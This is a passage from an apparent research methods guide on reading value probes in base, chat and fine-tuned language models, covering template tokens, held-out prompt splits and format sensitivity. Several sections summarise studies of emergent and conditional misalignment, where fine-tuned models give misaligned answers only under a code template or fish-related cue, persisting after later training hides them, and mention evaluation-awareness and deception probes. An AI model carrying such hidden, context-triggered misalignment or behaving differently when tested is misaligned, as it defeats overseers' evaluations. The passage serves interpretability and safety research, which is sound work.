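Pretraining may have included the markers in some model families and not in others, but a researcher can test for this. One test compares a marker's vector with the vectors of reserved tokens that appear in no text. If they are similar, the marker is probably untrained. Another test gives the base model many complete user messages in the template and records the probability of the end-of-turn marker after the last word of each. A probability near zero for all the messages suggests that the model never learned that the marker ends a turn.

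Raw text avoids the chat template's markers but takes the chat model out of its usual format. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) gave three chat models raw text and still built probes that separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. But truth and sentiment are properties of the text, while a preference may belong to the assistant that the template introduces. If so, raw text could weaken what the probe is meant to measure.

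A third option is to give each model its own natural format, but then the model and the reading position change together. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project by Gilg and colleagues, does this with Gemma-3-27B. It reads the chat model at the token that opens the assistant's turn and the base model at the last token of the prompt. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlation with utility was 0.82 for the chat model and 0.63 for the base model. The gap might mean that chat training builds up representations of value, or only that it teaches the model to gather information at turn markers, where the base model was not read. Both probes were also fitted to the chat model's utilities, which gives the chat model another advantage.

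Reading the chat model on raw text would help separate these explanations. If that gave a correlation of 0.70, the format and reading position would account for 0.12 of the 0.19 gap, leaving 0.07 between the two models on the same input. That 0.07 could be an underestimate, since raw text is the usual format for the base model but not for the chat model.

### What chat training changes at template tokens

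Crosscoders provide the most direct evidence on where chat training changes a model. A crosscoder is a network trained on two models' activations for the same text. It represents each pair of activations as a sum of a few learned features, each with one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model but substantial length in the chat model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

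In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the usual training loss makes many shared features look chat-only, because it penalizes the length of each direction and can push a weak one to zero. They switched to a version that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts. Of the chat-only features this version found, 40% were active mainly on template tokens, and 67% had at least a third of their activity there.

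They also tested whether these tokens affect the model's output. They ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's activations, but kept the chat model's own activations at the template tokens. This brought the predictions at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features they had ranked. Adding those features had closed about 50% of the gap between the two models in the first few tokens of the answer. This is a large effect for tokens that make up a small part of a conversation, although a substantial gap remained and Gemma 2 2B is a small model.

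Research on safety training points to the same part of the prompt. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models' decisions about harmful requests rely heavily on information gathered in the template tokens between the user's message and the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, in several model families, a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless content at the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

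Value probes can read preferences well at the tokens where a chat model gathers its assessment of a request, but chat training also changes the model most at those tokens. A large difference between base and chat scores there would be expected even if the two models had the same values.

The scale of the activations can change too. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model than in the base model. If chat training made every activation 20% longer and changed nothing else, every gap between outcomes' scores on a frozen probe would grow by 20%. The outcomes would keep their order, but the chat model would seem to have stronger preferences.

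### Two chat models that share a template

Most before-and-after comparisons are easier, because both models are chat models and use the same template. Gilg and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eleven versions of it, each fine-tuned to have a different character. They used no character prompt for any model, took the activations at the same token and applied a probe fitted on the original model. For all eleven versions, the probe's scores predicted the fine-tuned model's utilities better than the original model's utilities did. For a version trained to hide malice in its advice, the new utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original utilities and at 0.25 with the probe's scores. These results use the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe somewhat.

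In their experiment with a sadistic version of Qwen, the fine-tuned model's prompt didn't need to include the persona description. Only half of the sadistic conversations in the training data included it, so the researchers could have read the fine-tuned model without it to see whether the original probe's failure there depended on the prompt. Comparing the two experiments can't settle this, because they also differ in model, training data and how extreme the new character is.

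A shared template still leaves one difference, which is how much of the fine-tuning used it. The formula for a single training step can be added up over N examples. If example i produces the incoming vector aᵢ and the gradient gᵢ, the output for a new incoming vector a′ changes by about

−η Σᵢ gᵢ (aᵢ · a′)

a′ resembles the vectors from only a few training examples at a content token but from nearly all of them at a template token, because the same marker appears in the same place whatever the user wrote. The parts of the gradients that agree across examples therefore add up and shift the template token's activation, even for outcomes unrelated to the training data. After 10,000 examples in the template, this shift could be considerable. Fine-tuning on plain documents should shift template tokens less and content tokens more.

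Two models trained on the same information could therefore show different score changes at the end-of-turn marker only because one learned it from conversations and the other from articles. It is worth recording what share of the fine-tuning examples used the template and which of their tokens counted towards the loss.

### Comparing the reading positions

Within one model, a probe's accuracy depends little on which turn-boundary token it reads. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B and found a best correlation of 0.835 at the role marker and 0.825 at the end-of-turn marker. The newline before the answer did about as well, while an average over the task's own tokens did visibly worse. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the role marker and the final newline were slightly better than the end-of-turn marker, so Gilg and colleagues used the newline for that model. In the middle and later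 layers, probes fitted at different positions pointed in nearly the same direction.

Two token positions may register a change in preferences differently even if probes at both are equally accurate in one model. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and gave Gemma a prewritten reply that carried out each task. At the end of the reply, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 below harmless ones, but 1.15 above them when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. At the end of the user's message, the same persona narrowed the gap without reversing it. The first reading suggests that the model's preferences flipped, and the second suggests that they weakened. The change came from a prompt here, but there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would avoid the same problem.

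The token position matters more if the prompt asks for a choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied whether Qwen3-4B prefers sooner or later rewards. The activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were cleanly separated three tokens later, at the role marker. The model seems to settle on its answer while it processes the template. Gilg and colleagues' probing prompts contain only one task and nothing to choose, which may be why results at their token positions agree so well.

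A reading from a two-option question can also mix a preference for an outcome with a preference for a position. Gilg and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts in Gemma. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, saved the activation at the end-of-turn marker, and pasted it into a run with the order reversed. In one set of tests, the model's choice flipped about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, it still flipped about 31% of the time, so the activation partly encodes whether an option is first or second. A value probe should therefore read outcomes one at a time. If that isn't possible, the researcher should average the readings over both orders.

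The layer should be chosen just as carefully. Copying activations in a single layer barely changed the model's choices up to layer 24, flipped more than half of them from layer 28 to layer 34, and barely changed them again at layer 35. Probes could still predict preferences well past that point. A probe in a late layer can thus be accurate even though the model has already used the information, and a change there may not affect the answer.

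Raw text has no turn markers, so the activation has to come from the last content token or an average over tokens. The last content token in "You receive a kayak" is part of the word "kayak", while in "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" it is a percent sign. Its activation reflects that token and what is likely to follow, as well as the outcome as a whole. Ending every outcome with a full stop removes the difference in the token itself.

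### Averages and unusually large activations

A researcher can also combine several tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual rules, which include the mean, the maximum, and weighted sums that give more weight to some tokens than others. For a linear probe, averaging the activations of n tokens gives the same result as averaging their scores:

w · [(1/n) Σₜ hₜ] + b = (1/n) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

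No rule for which tokens to read is best for every concept. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum did in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token works best for environmental content, and the maximum works best for social and governance content. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the step at which an AI agent made its decisive mistake. On one dataset, averaging over all the tokens of a step found the right step 39% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 29% for the last token alone.

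These comparisons don't cover short outcomes in a template. The Qwen template above adds roughly 30 tokens, while "You receive a kayak" has about five, so an average over the whole prompt would give the outcome only about a seventh of the weight. Most of the template tokens come before the outcome, so their activations are the same for every prompt within a model, but fine-tuning can change them. The average should therefore cover only the content tokens.

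The start-of-text token can distort an average even more, because its activation is often far longer than any other. If it has length 1,000 in a 20-token text and the others have length 10, it contributes 50 to the length of the average, while the other 19 tokens together contribute at most 9.5. No text precedes this token, so its activation is the same for every prompt in a given model, but its share of the average shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If fine-tuning raises the start token's own score by 10, the average rises by 2 in a five-token text and by 0.5 in a 20-token text, so shorter outcomes would appear to have gained more value than longer ones.

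In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to show that these tokens can behave differently in base and chat models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. On ordinary web text, autoencoders trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on its chat version, except for fewer than 1% of activations, which were unusually large. Start-of-text tokens made up 63% of these outliers in the base version and 53% in the chat version, where another 46% were newlines. In the first version of Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed the weights unusually much, the match broke down for other activations too.

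The newlines matter because a newline is often the last token of a templated prompt. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe can work well on that token in Qwen, but it makes sense to check the length of the activations in both models first.

When a probe's scores are averaged over a response, both models should process the same prewritten text, because they will usually write different responses. Even then, the choice of tokens can reverse the effect of a change in format. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a deception probe fitted on role-play dialogues had an AUC of 0.22 on 912 multiple-choice responses when it averaged over the whole response. A second probe, fitted and applied to the last four tokens only, reached 0.58. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the first AUC to 0.43 and lowered the second to 0.39. This also removed the reasoning from the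 responses, so the change in format may not be the only cause. But a researcher who had tested only one averaging rule would have been wrong to assume that the other would shift in the same direction.

### A procedure for reading both models

1. Build each string once, with one template, and convert it into token ids, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. Give the same list of ids to both models. If the models have different vocabularies, compare the lists token by token and explain every difference. Save the lists with the results, including any system text, date or thinking tags that the template added.
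2. Locate each reading position by what the token is, not by counting from the end. Print the token at that position for a few prompts from each model.
3. Run every outcome both in the template and as raw text with a fixed final full stop. The wording of the question, the system prompt and the form of answer should stay constant at this stage.
4. In the template, record at least the end-of-turn marker and the role marker. In raw text, record the last token and the average over the content without the start token. Note the length of the activations at each position in both models.
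5. Fit a separate probe on the original model for each format and position, then freeze all of them. A probe fitted at one position may work at another, but a difference between the two readings would then be harder to interpret.

The extra readings need little compute or storage. Running 500 outcomes through two models in two formats takes 2,000 passes, and each pass yields the activations at every position and layer. Storing the activations from four positions in one layer, with 4,096 two-byte entries per position, takes about 65 megabytes for all 2,000 passes.

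Scores from different probes have different units, so researchers should divide each change by the standard deviation of the original model's scores for that probe. Suppose the score for an outcome rises by 0.8 standard deviations at the end-of-turn marker, 0.7 at the role marker, and 0.1 in both raw-text readings. This change depends on the template, and it could be either the shared shift that training leaves on template tokens or a real change in what the model prefers when it acts as an assistant. If unrelated outcomes rise by the same amount in the template, the shared shift is the more likely explanation. The results should include all four numbers, because readers can't tell from the 0.8 alone that the change depends on the template.

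## Building held-out prompts for both models

Researchers usually call a prompt held-out if they did not use it to fit the probe. A before-and-after comparison needs prompts that are also missing from the fine-tuning data. A prompt can meet either condition without the other, and the two conditions protect against different errors.

Prompts from the fitting data make the probe look too accurate on the original model. Measured utilities contain noise, and the regression fits some of it, so a frozen probe predicts utilities better for its fitting prompts than for others. Fine-tuning shifts the activations and removes some of this fit to noise, so the probe's accuracy can fall even if the model's preferences stay the same. Prompts from the fine-tuning data also distort the comparison, however carefully the researcher fitted the probe, because the fine-tuned model has already seen them.

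Most published splits only keep the test prompts out of the probe's fitting data. Tsatsos, for example, tests safety probes on 2,474 prompts "never used for training". The probes weren't fitted on those prompts, but the paper doesn't check whether the fine-tuned models had trained on them. This omission matters less than it would for a value probe, because Tsatsos tests whether a probe still detects harmful requests, not whether a model's values have changed.

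### Reserving outcomes before fine-tuning

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to set aside a random sample of outcomes from the pool before fitting the probe or fine-tuning the model. The reserved outcomes then differ from those used for training only by chance.

Researchers should reserve whole outcomes for the test set, not individual pairs. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If a researcher shuffles those pairs and puts 36 in the training set and 9 in the test set, an outcome stays out of training only if its nine pairs are exactly the test pairs. The chance of this happening to any of the ten is about 1 in 89 million. If the researcher instead reserves three outcomes and fine-tunes only on pairs of the other seven, none of the three appears in the training pairs.

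| | Split by pair | Split by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs used for fine-tuning | 36 | 21 |
| Test pairs with two trained outcomes | 9 (almost certainly) | 0 |
| Test pairs with two new outcomes | 0 | 3 |
| Pairs with one trained and one new outcome, kept out of fine-tuning | 0 | 21 |

Splitting by pair, as Mazeika and colleagues seem to have done for their utility-control data, exposes the model to every outcome during training. Splitting by outcome keeps the reserved outcomes out of training but leaves fewer than half of the pairs to train on. The researcher still needs the 21 mixed pairs, which each match a trained outcome with a reserved one. Utilities have no natural zero, so the model's choices on these pairs are needed to put both groups of outcomes on one scale after fine-tuning.

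Biologists face the same problem when they predict which drugs act on which proteins. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) tested a crude rule based only on how often each drug or protein interacted with anything in the training data. The rule did about as well as the most advanced models on randomly split pairs, but fell close to chance on test sets where each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative pairs. For preferences, an outcome's record of wins is a valid cue, because an outcome that usually wins does have a high utility. But the record provides no information about outcomes outside the training data.

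Ahmadian and colleagues consider fully separate sets of items impractical because they require too much data. This is less of a problem for value probes, because a value researcher can write fifty more outcomes and ask the model about them, whereas a biologist has a limited stock of measured interactions. They also warn that a model can infer the record of a new item from similar items, and this applies to value probes too. So "You receive $10", "You receive $500,000" and every paraphrase of either should go on the same side of the split.

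### Holding out topics, sources and question frames

Outcomes held out at random cover the same topics as the trained ones. Testing on them can show that a change extends beyond the exact training items, but not that it extends to other topics. To test whether it does, the researcher has to keep whole topics out of fine-tuning.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that measures how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They sorted 3,202 test prompts into 15 subject areas and, for each fine-tuned model, dropped the prompts on the same subject as its fine-tuning data. For example, they don't test a model fine-tuned on insecure code with requests for malware. The rule depends only on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so the original and fine-tuned models always answer the same prompts. They don't report results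 for any type of behaviour with fewer than 100 prompts left. They score written answers and fit no probe, but the same filter would work for probe prompts.

Prompts from one source can also share quirks of style unrelated to topic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing the dataset. A separate classifier, given features of the activations, identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

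One left-out source is not enough to measure this loss. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, reports that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across ordinary cross-validation folds. If value probes varied as much, the average over five left-out sources would still have a standard error of about 0.12.

Sharing sources between training and test data doesn't always inflate results. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes that detect rule violations, 68% of the test cases came from a rule that also appeared in training. Removing those cases left the overall AUC almost unchanged. In one area of law it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained there, so the standard error is about 0.09. This was also the worst of 19 areas, so much of the drop could be chance. Scoring a value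 probe with and without the overlapping prompts is worthwhile before discarding most of a test set.

Researchers should also hold out question frames, keeping all variants of a frame together. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with stories, leaving out one of eight scenario types at a time, along with all its templates, questions and narrative variants. A researcher who words a preference question in five ways and trains on four of them has not really held out the fifth. The same applies to outcome descriptions. If every trained outcome begins "You receive", a held-out outcome that begins the same way is new only in its last few words. Fine-tuning should therefore exclude at least one question wording and one way of phrasing outcomes.

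### The splits in a preference-probing study

Gilg and colleagues give a good example of how to hold prompts out from the probe. Their 6,000 tasks come from five public sources: real ChatGPT conversations (WildChat), short instructions (Alpaca), competition problems (MATH), requests that tend to provoke refusals (BailBench) and prompts that set values against each other (STRESS-TEST). They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the ridge regression's penalty strength, and 1,000 to test the result. The middle group is necessary because choosing the penalty on the test tasks would tune the probe to them.

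They also measured the utilities for fitting and testing in separate runs on separate tasks. A Thurstonian model estimates all the utilities in a run together, so an error in one task's utility can spread to the tasks compared with it. If fitting and test tasks were in the same run, they could share some of these errors, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

A language model assigned each task to one of 14 topics so that whole topics could be held out. The probe was fitted on 13 topics and used to predict the utilities of tasks in the remaining one, with each topic held out in turn.

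| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on left-out topics | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 | 75%, then 70% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 | 89%, then 76% |

The last column shows the squared correlations. Qwen's probe does better in both tests but loses more on new topics, so accuracy on familiar topics is a poor guide to how well a probe will generalize.

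These topic results have two limits. The topic labels are imperfect, since a second language model chose the same topic for 88.2% of 2,822 tasks, so the fitting data probably still contains some tasks related to a left-out topic. Gilg and colleagues also pooled the predictions for all topics before computing the correlation. A probe could get a high pooled correlation by predicting that the model prefers stories to harmful requests, even if it ranked the stories poorly among themselves. A researcher who plans to compare scores within one held-out topic should therefore compute the accuracy within that topic.

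The baseline text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell further behind the probes on left-out topics, as expected if it relied more on a task's subject. It is a strict baseline because it may represent some evaluation of its own. It is also useful in a before-and-after comparison. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the encoder, so the encoder's predictions can show whether trained and held-out prompts have similar content.

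They removed one source at a time, then refitted both the utilities and the Gemma probe on the remaining tasks. The cosine between the new and original probe directions ranged from 0.959 without BailBench to 0.705 (an angle of about 45 degrees) without Alpaca. The utilities of the remaining tasks changed much less, correlating with the original ones at 0.931 or more. This test measures how stable the direction is, not how well the refitted probe predicts the missing source. Refitted probes need the same task pool for both models, because changing the pool alone can rotate the direction considerably.

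None of these splits separates the tasks from the fine-tuning data. Gilg and colleagues could not have held any tasks out of the Llama characters' training data, because other researchers had trained those characters. They did train the sadistic version of Qwen themselves, on 1,485 examples that included harmful medical and financial advice. The task pool contains many harmful requests, and some presumably resemble those examples in topic, even if none appears there word for word.

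### Matching trained and held-out prompts

A random split balances the two groups on average, but they can still differ noticeably when each has only a few dozen outcomes. To prevent this, the researcher can sort the pool by original utility, pair neighbours of similar length and phrasing, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair to reserve. The two outcomes in a pair should not be near-duplicates, or training on one will in effect train the model on the other. "You receive a kayak" could be paired with "You receive a toaster" if the model values them about equally, but not with "You receive a canoe". If the fine-tuning targets one topic, such as animal welfare, some of the pairs should come from that topic.

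Original utility matters because drift can affect high and low scores differently. Suppose fine-tuning stretches all scores by 20% around their mean and changes nothing else. Trained outcomes that started 1.5 above the mean then rise by 0.3, while held-out outcomes at the mean don't change. The difference looks like an effect of training on the specific outcomes that rose.

A researcher who elicits new utilities and trains on the outcomes the model seems to like least will include some that scored low because of measurement error. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance, outcomes with an average measured utility of −1.5 will average about −1.1 when measured again, even without fine-tuning. Held-out outcomes chosen in the same way show the same rise, so it cancels when the two sets are compared.

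Vocabulary needs matching because probes react to single words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious requests on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of these prompts. A value probe may respond similarly to "die" or "free". Devbunova matched the whole length distribution of her two prompt sets, not just the average. She also checked the rewritten prompts for leftovers of their old format, such as "Answer:" fields.

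A simple classifier can test whether the trained and untrained items are well matched. *FiMMIA* (2025), a paper on detecting training data, trains one on surface features of the items, without using the model under study. If both groups come from the same distribution, the classifier's AUC should be about 0.5. Most of the recent benchmarks the paper checked failed this test. For outcomes, word counts and length would work as features. With 75 outcomes in each group, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.70 would be cause for concern but 0.55 would not. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule out differences among unusual items, as *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out, so it also makes sense to read the longest and strangest outcomes in both groups.

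The prompt set has to be final before anyone computes the fine-tuned model's scores. A dated file should list every prompt with its group, topic, source and frame, along with the rules for excluding prompts. Otherwise researchers can easily find reasons to drop prompts whose results they dislike. Suppose 75 outcomes have score changes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dropping the five largest increases moves the mean to about −0.14, a shift larger than the standard error of 0.12.

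### Prompts too far from the probe's own data

A researcher trying to avoid exposure can end up with prompts on which the probe works poorly. In Tsatsos, the original models' probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the prompt set they were trained on, with each group of related prompts left out in turn, but 0.669 to 0.840 on the independent prompts. The frozen probes then did about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the originals. This stability is not necessarily reassuring, because a probe that detects little in either model will also give stable results.

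How much a probe degrades on a new dataset depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model's answer is correct on each of three datasets, applied them unchanged to the other two, and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common class. In Llama, the average margin was 18.9 percentage points on the dataset used for fitting and 15.2 on the others. In Gemma and Qwen, the margin on the other datasets was negative.

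Low probe accuracy makes a real change in values hard to detect. Suppose preferences for the held-out outcomes rise by one standard deviation, and the expected rise in the probe's score, also in standard deviations, equals the score's correlation with utility. If that correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.87, detecting the rise against the same noise takes about 19 times as many prompts. A result near zero may then mean only that the probe has stopped working.

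The researcher can check the probe by asking each model to choose between pairs of the same held-out outcomes, in both orders, and counting how often it prefers the one with the higher probe score. For 400 pairs, this takes 800 questions per model. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because pairs share outcomes. The researcher must collect new choices from both models, because a probe that correctly followed a change in preferences would look wrong if the fine-tuned model's scores were judged by the original model's choices.

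| Accuracy on the original model | Accuracy on the fine-tuned model | Interpretation of the score change |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe works in both models, so a change near zero is informative |
| Low | Low | The probe doesn't work on these prompts, and a change near zero means little |
| High | Low | The frozen probe has lost track of the fine-tuned model's preferences |
| Low | High | Often chance or a cue that fine-tuning introduced; repeat with more prompts |

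The sadistic Qwen belongs in the third row because the original probe's scores no longer predicted its choices. Even when the probe is accurate in both models, a change in its scores may not reflect a change in values. If every score shifts by the same amount, as in the earlier chat-template example, their order stays the same and so does the probe's accuracy.

Accuracy can also look low because the held-out outcomes are too close in utility. If a probe correlates with utility at 0.87 across a whole pool, the correlation will be about 0.66 within a topic that has half the spread in utility and the same error in the scores. Comparing accuracy on pairs where the model has a clear preference reduces this problem.

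The best main test set is a random sample of the prompts collected for the probe, set aside before fitting the probe or fine-tuning the model. These prompts are as similar to the fitting data as new prompts can be, so the probe is unlikely to fail on them in the original model. Topics and sources left out of the fitting data can then serve as harder tests, with the probe's accuracy checked separately on each.

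### When nothing was reserved

Often the fine-tuned model already exists and its developers held out no outcomes. The researcher can still write new ones, search the fine-tuning data for matches as described earlier, and drop any outcome that has a close match. Because the new outcomes were written after fine-tuning, nobody can have deliberately copied them into the data, but an obvious one such as "You win the lottery" may well be there anyway. If the data are not available, the researcher can't rule out such matches, or shared topics and frames.

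The larger problem is that new outcomes differ from the trained ones in ways besides being absent from the fine-tuning data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* explains why this is common in tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. Items collected later mention later events, and even a careful attempt to repeat the original procedure introduces small differences. Later events are a particular problem for a value probe, since both models may have too little information about them to show a stable preference. It is better to match the original list in phrasing, length and range of subjects, and to avoid dated references.

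*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that showing a model trained on an item requires knowing how the item would score if the model had not trained on it. Items collected after training can't be used to estimate that score, because they come from a different distribution. The same objection applies to any claim that a gap between trained and new outcomes measures exposure.

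*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs its test on a second, "blind" model that trained on neither set of items, and counts only the excess over that model's result. In a before-and-after comparison, the original model is available to serve as the blind model, as long as it had no special exposure to either set. Subtracting its result gives the difference of differences described earlier. If trained outcomes score 0.4 above new ones in the original model and 1.0 above them in the fine-tuned model, the remaining 0.6 still needs explaining.

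This subtraction works only if fine-tuning would have changed scores on both sets equally had neither been in the training data. That is plausible for a random split but uncertain for outcomes written by different people at different times, because general drift can depend on style and length. Some of the 0.6 could therefore come from differences in how the two sets were written. A second set of new outcomes by another author gives a rough estimate of how much. If the score changes for the two new sets differ by 0.3, a gap of 0.6 is weak evidence of an effect specific to the trained outcomes.

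## Checking whether the result depends on how the question is asked

Testing on held-out outcomes shows whether a change extends to new content, but not whether it extends to other kinds of question. A model fine-tuned on choices between options A and B may favour a kayak in A/B questions but treat it in ordinary conversation as it did before fine-tuning. A sound comparison therefore presents the same outcomes in several formats.

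### Why fine-tuning ties a change to its format

If every fine-tuning example is an A/B question, the model can lower the training loss equally well by learning to favour kayaks everywhere or only when the A/B wording is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Conditional misalignment* to explain emergent misalignment. They hypothesize that fine-tuning shifts a model's overall tendencies and also creates tendencies that depend on features of the context, such as a code template.

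Other parts of the training can favour changing preferences only for certain question formats. In the utility-control experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, the loss penalizes changes in activations on general instructions. Changing preferences everywhere would probably increase this penalty more than changing them only in A/B questions.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, gave more harmful answers the closer a prompt was to the training data. They used the original models' activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They picked the best layer for each combination,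 which somewhat exaggerates the first correlation.

They also rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into short programs. The new format lowered the share of misaligned answers for every model and dataset, by 52.5% on average. For each fine-tuned model, they also computed the direction in activation space associated with its misaligned answers. Two datasets in advice format, medical and financial, gave directions with an average cosine of 0.77. In another model, the medical data and its code version gave directions with a cosine of only 0.46. A frozen value probe could therefore show quite different changes after fine-tuning on the same content in two formats.

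### Changes that standard questions miss

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data in various proportions. They then asked eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the same questions both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

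| Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions, all mixes up to 90% insecure code | Code template, 20% insecure code | Code template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | at most 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The averages hide large differences between questions. For some questions, misalignment under the code template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, and this pattern held across repeated training runs. A sweep over formats should therefore report results for each question as well as the average.

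The topic of a question can also be a cue. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. They then tested the models on matched pairs of questions, one version involving fish or the sea and one not. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the versions without fish or the sea. The code and fish experiments show that a change can depend on either format or topic, so researchers have to vary the two separately.

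Later training can hide a change without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless chats. Afterwards, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the code template it still gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. This rate is small, but it shows that a model can have several trained formats from different stages of training, and that testing in the most recent one may reveal the least.

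All these results are based on written answers, and they don't directly predict what a value probe would show. Judge models classify each answer as misaligned or not, so activations could shift considerably on standard questions before any answer was classified as misaligned. A probe might then detect a change in both formats, or it might miss the change under the code template if that change is at right angles to the probe's direction. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the activations of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but the researchers also found the mixing effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, so someone could run the test there. Until then, it is safest to treat unchanged behaviour on standard prompts as weak evidence of unchanged values.

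### How a format moves a probe when the weights stay fixed

A probe's reading can depend on format even without fine-tuning. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* shows this with Gemma 2 2B, whose weights stayed fixed. The model assigned labels such as "insult" and "threat" to online comments. The researchers fitted linear probes for the labels under a short starting instruction, then adapted the prompt by rewriting the instruction, adding learned vectors to the input, or feeding learned vectors into the attention mechanism at every layer.

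The original probes scored about 0.8 under the starting instruction but only 0.16 to 0.73 under the adapted prompts. New probes fitted under each adapted prompt scored 0.74 to 0.80, so the activations still contained information about the labels, but the old probe weights no longer detected it reliably. Meaningless padding also degraded the original probes, but it made the model's answers worse, whereas the adapted prompts improved them.

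Part of the shift in activations is the same for every comment, so it would raise or lower all scores together without changing the differences between them. At layer 6, this common part made up 95 to 98% of the squared size of the shift (lowest for padding). At layer 18, it made up 57 to 68% for the adapted prompts and 48% for padding. The rest of the shift varies between comments and can change how they rank, so subtracting the average shift would leave much of the problem at layer 18.

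Earlier turns of a conversation can also change a probe's result. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They measured the separation by a margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, summed over all questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, turned the margin negative. An ethics direction flipped in the same way.

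The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the fitting data, which gave them a direction that such prompts no longer reversed. Other contexts could still reverse it. When they replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, the margin turned negative for questions on that subject but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. Using a conversation written by another model made little difference, but clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect.

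The study tested only a few conversations, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed little. Still, the result shows that a common check, testing a value probe on neutral outcomes in a new context, could find the probe perfectly stable even when its readings of the relevant outcomes had reversed. The format sweep therefore has to include the outcomes that fine-tuning was supposed to affect.

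Layout may matter more than style. Devbunova tested a probe for separating test questions from ordinary requests. It labelled nearly all ordinary requests in benchmark layout as tests, but almost none of those she rewrote in a formal academic tone without changing their structure. A sweep that only rewords the question could miss this sensitivity to layout.

Her remedy was to fit the probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently. This worked well on other prompts from the same four datasets, though the probe may have partly learned to recognize the datasets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use. This matching keeps format differences out of the fitting data, but the researcher still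 has to test whether the probe works in another format.

### Robustness checks on unmodified models

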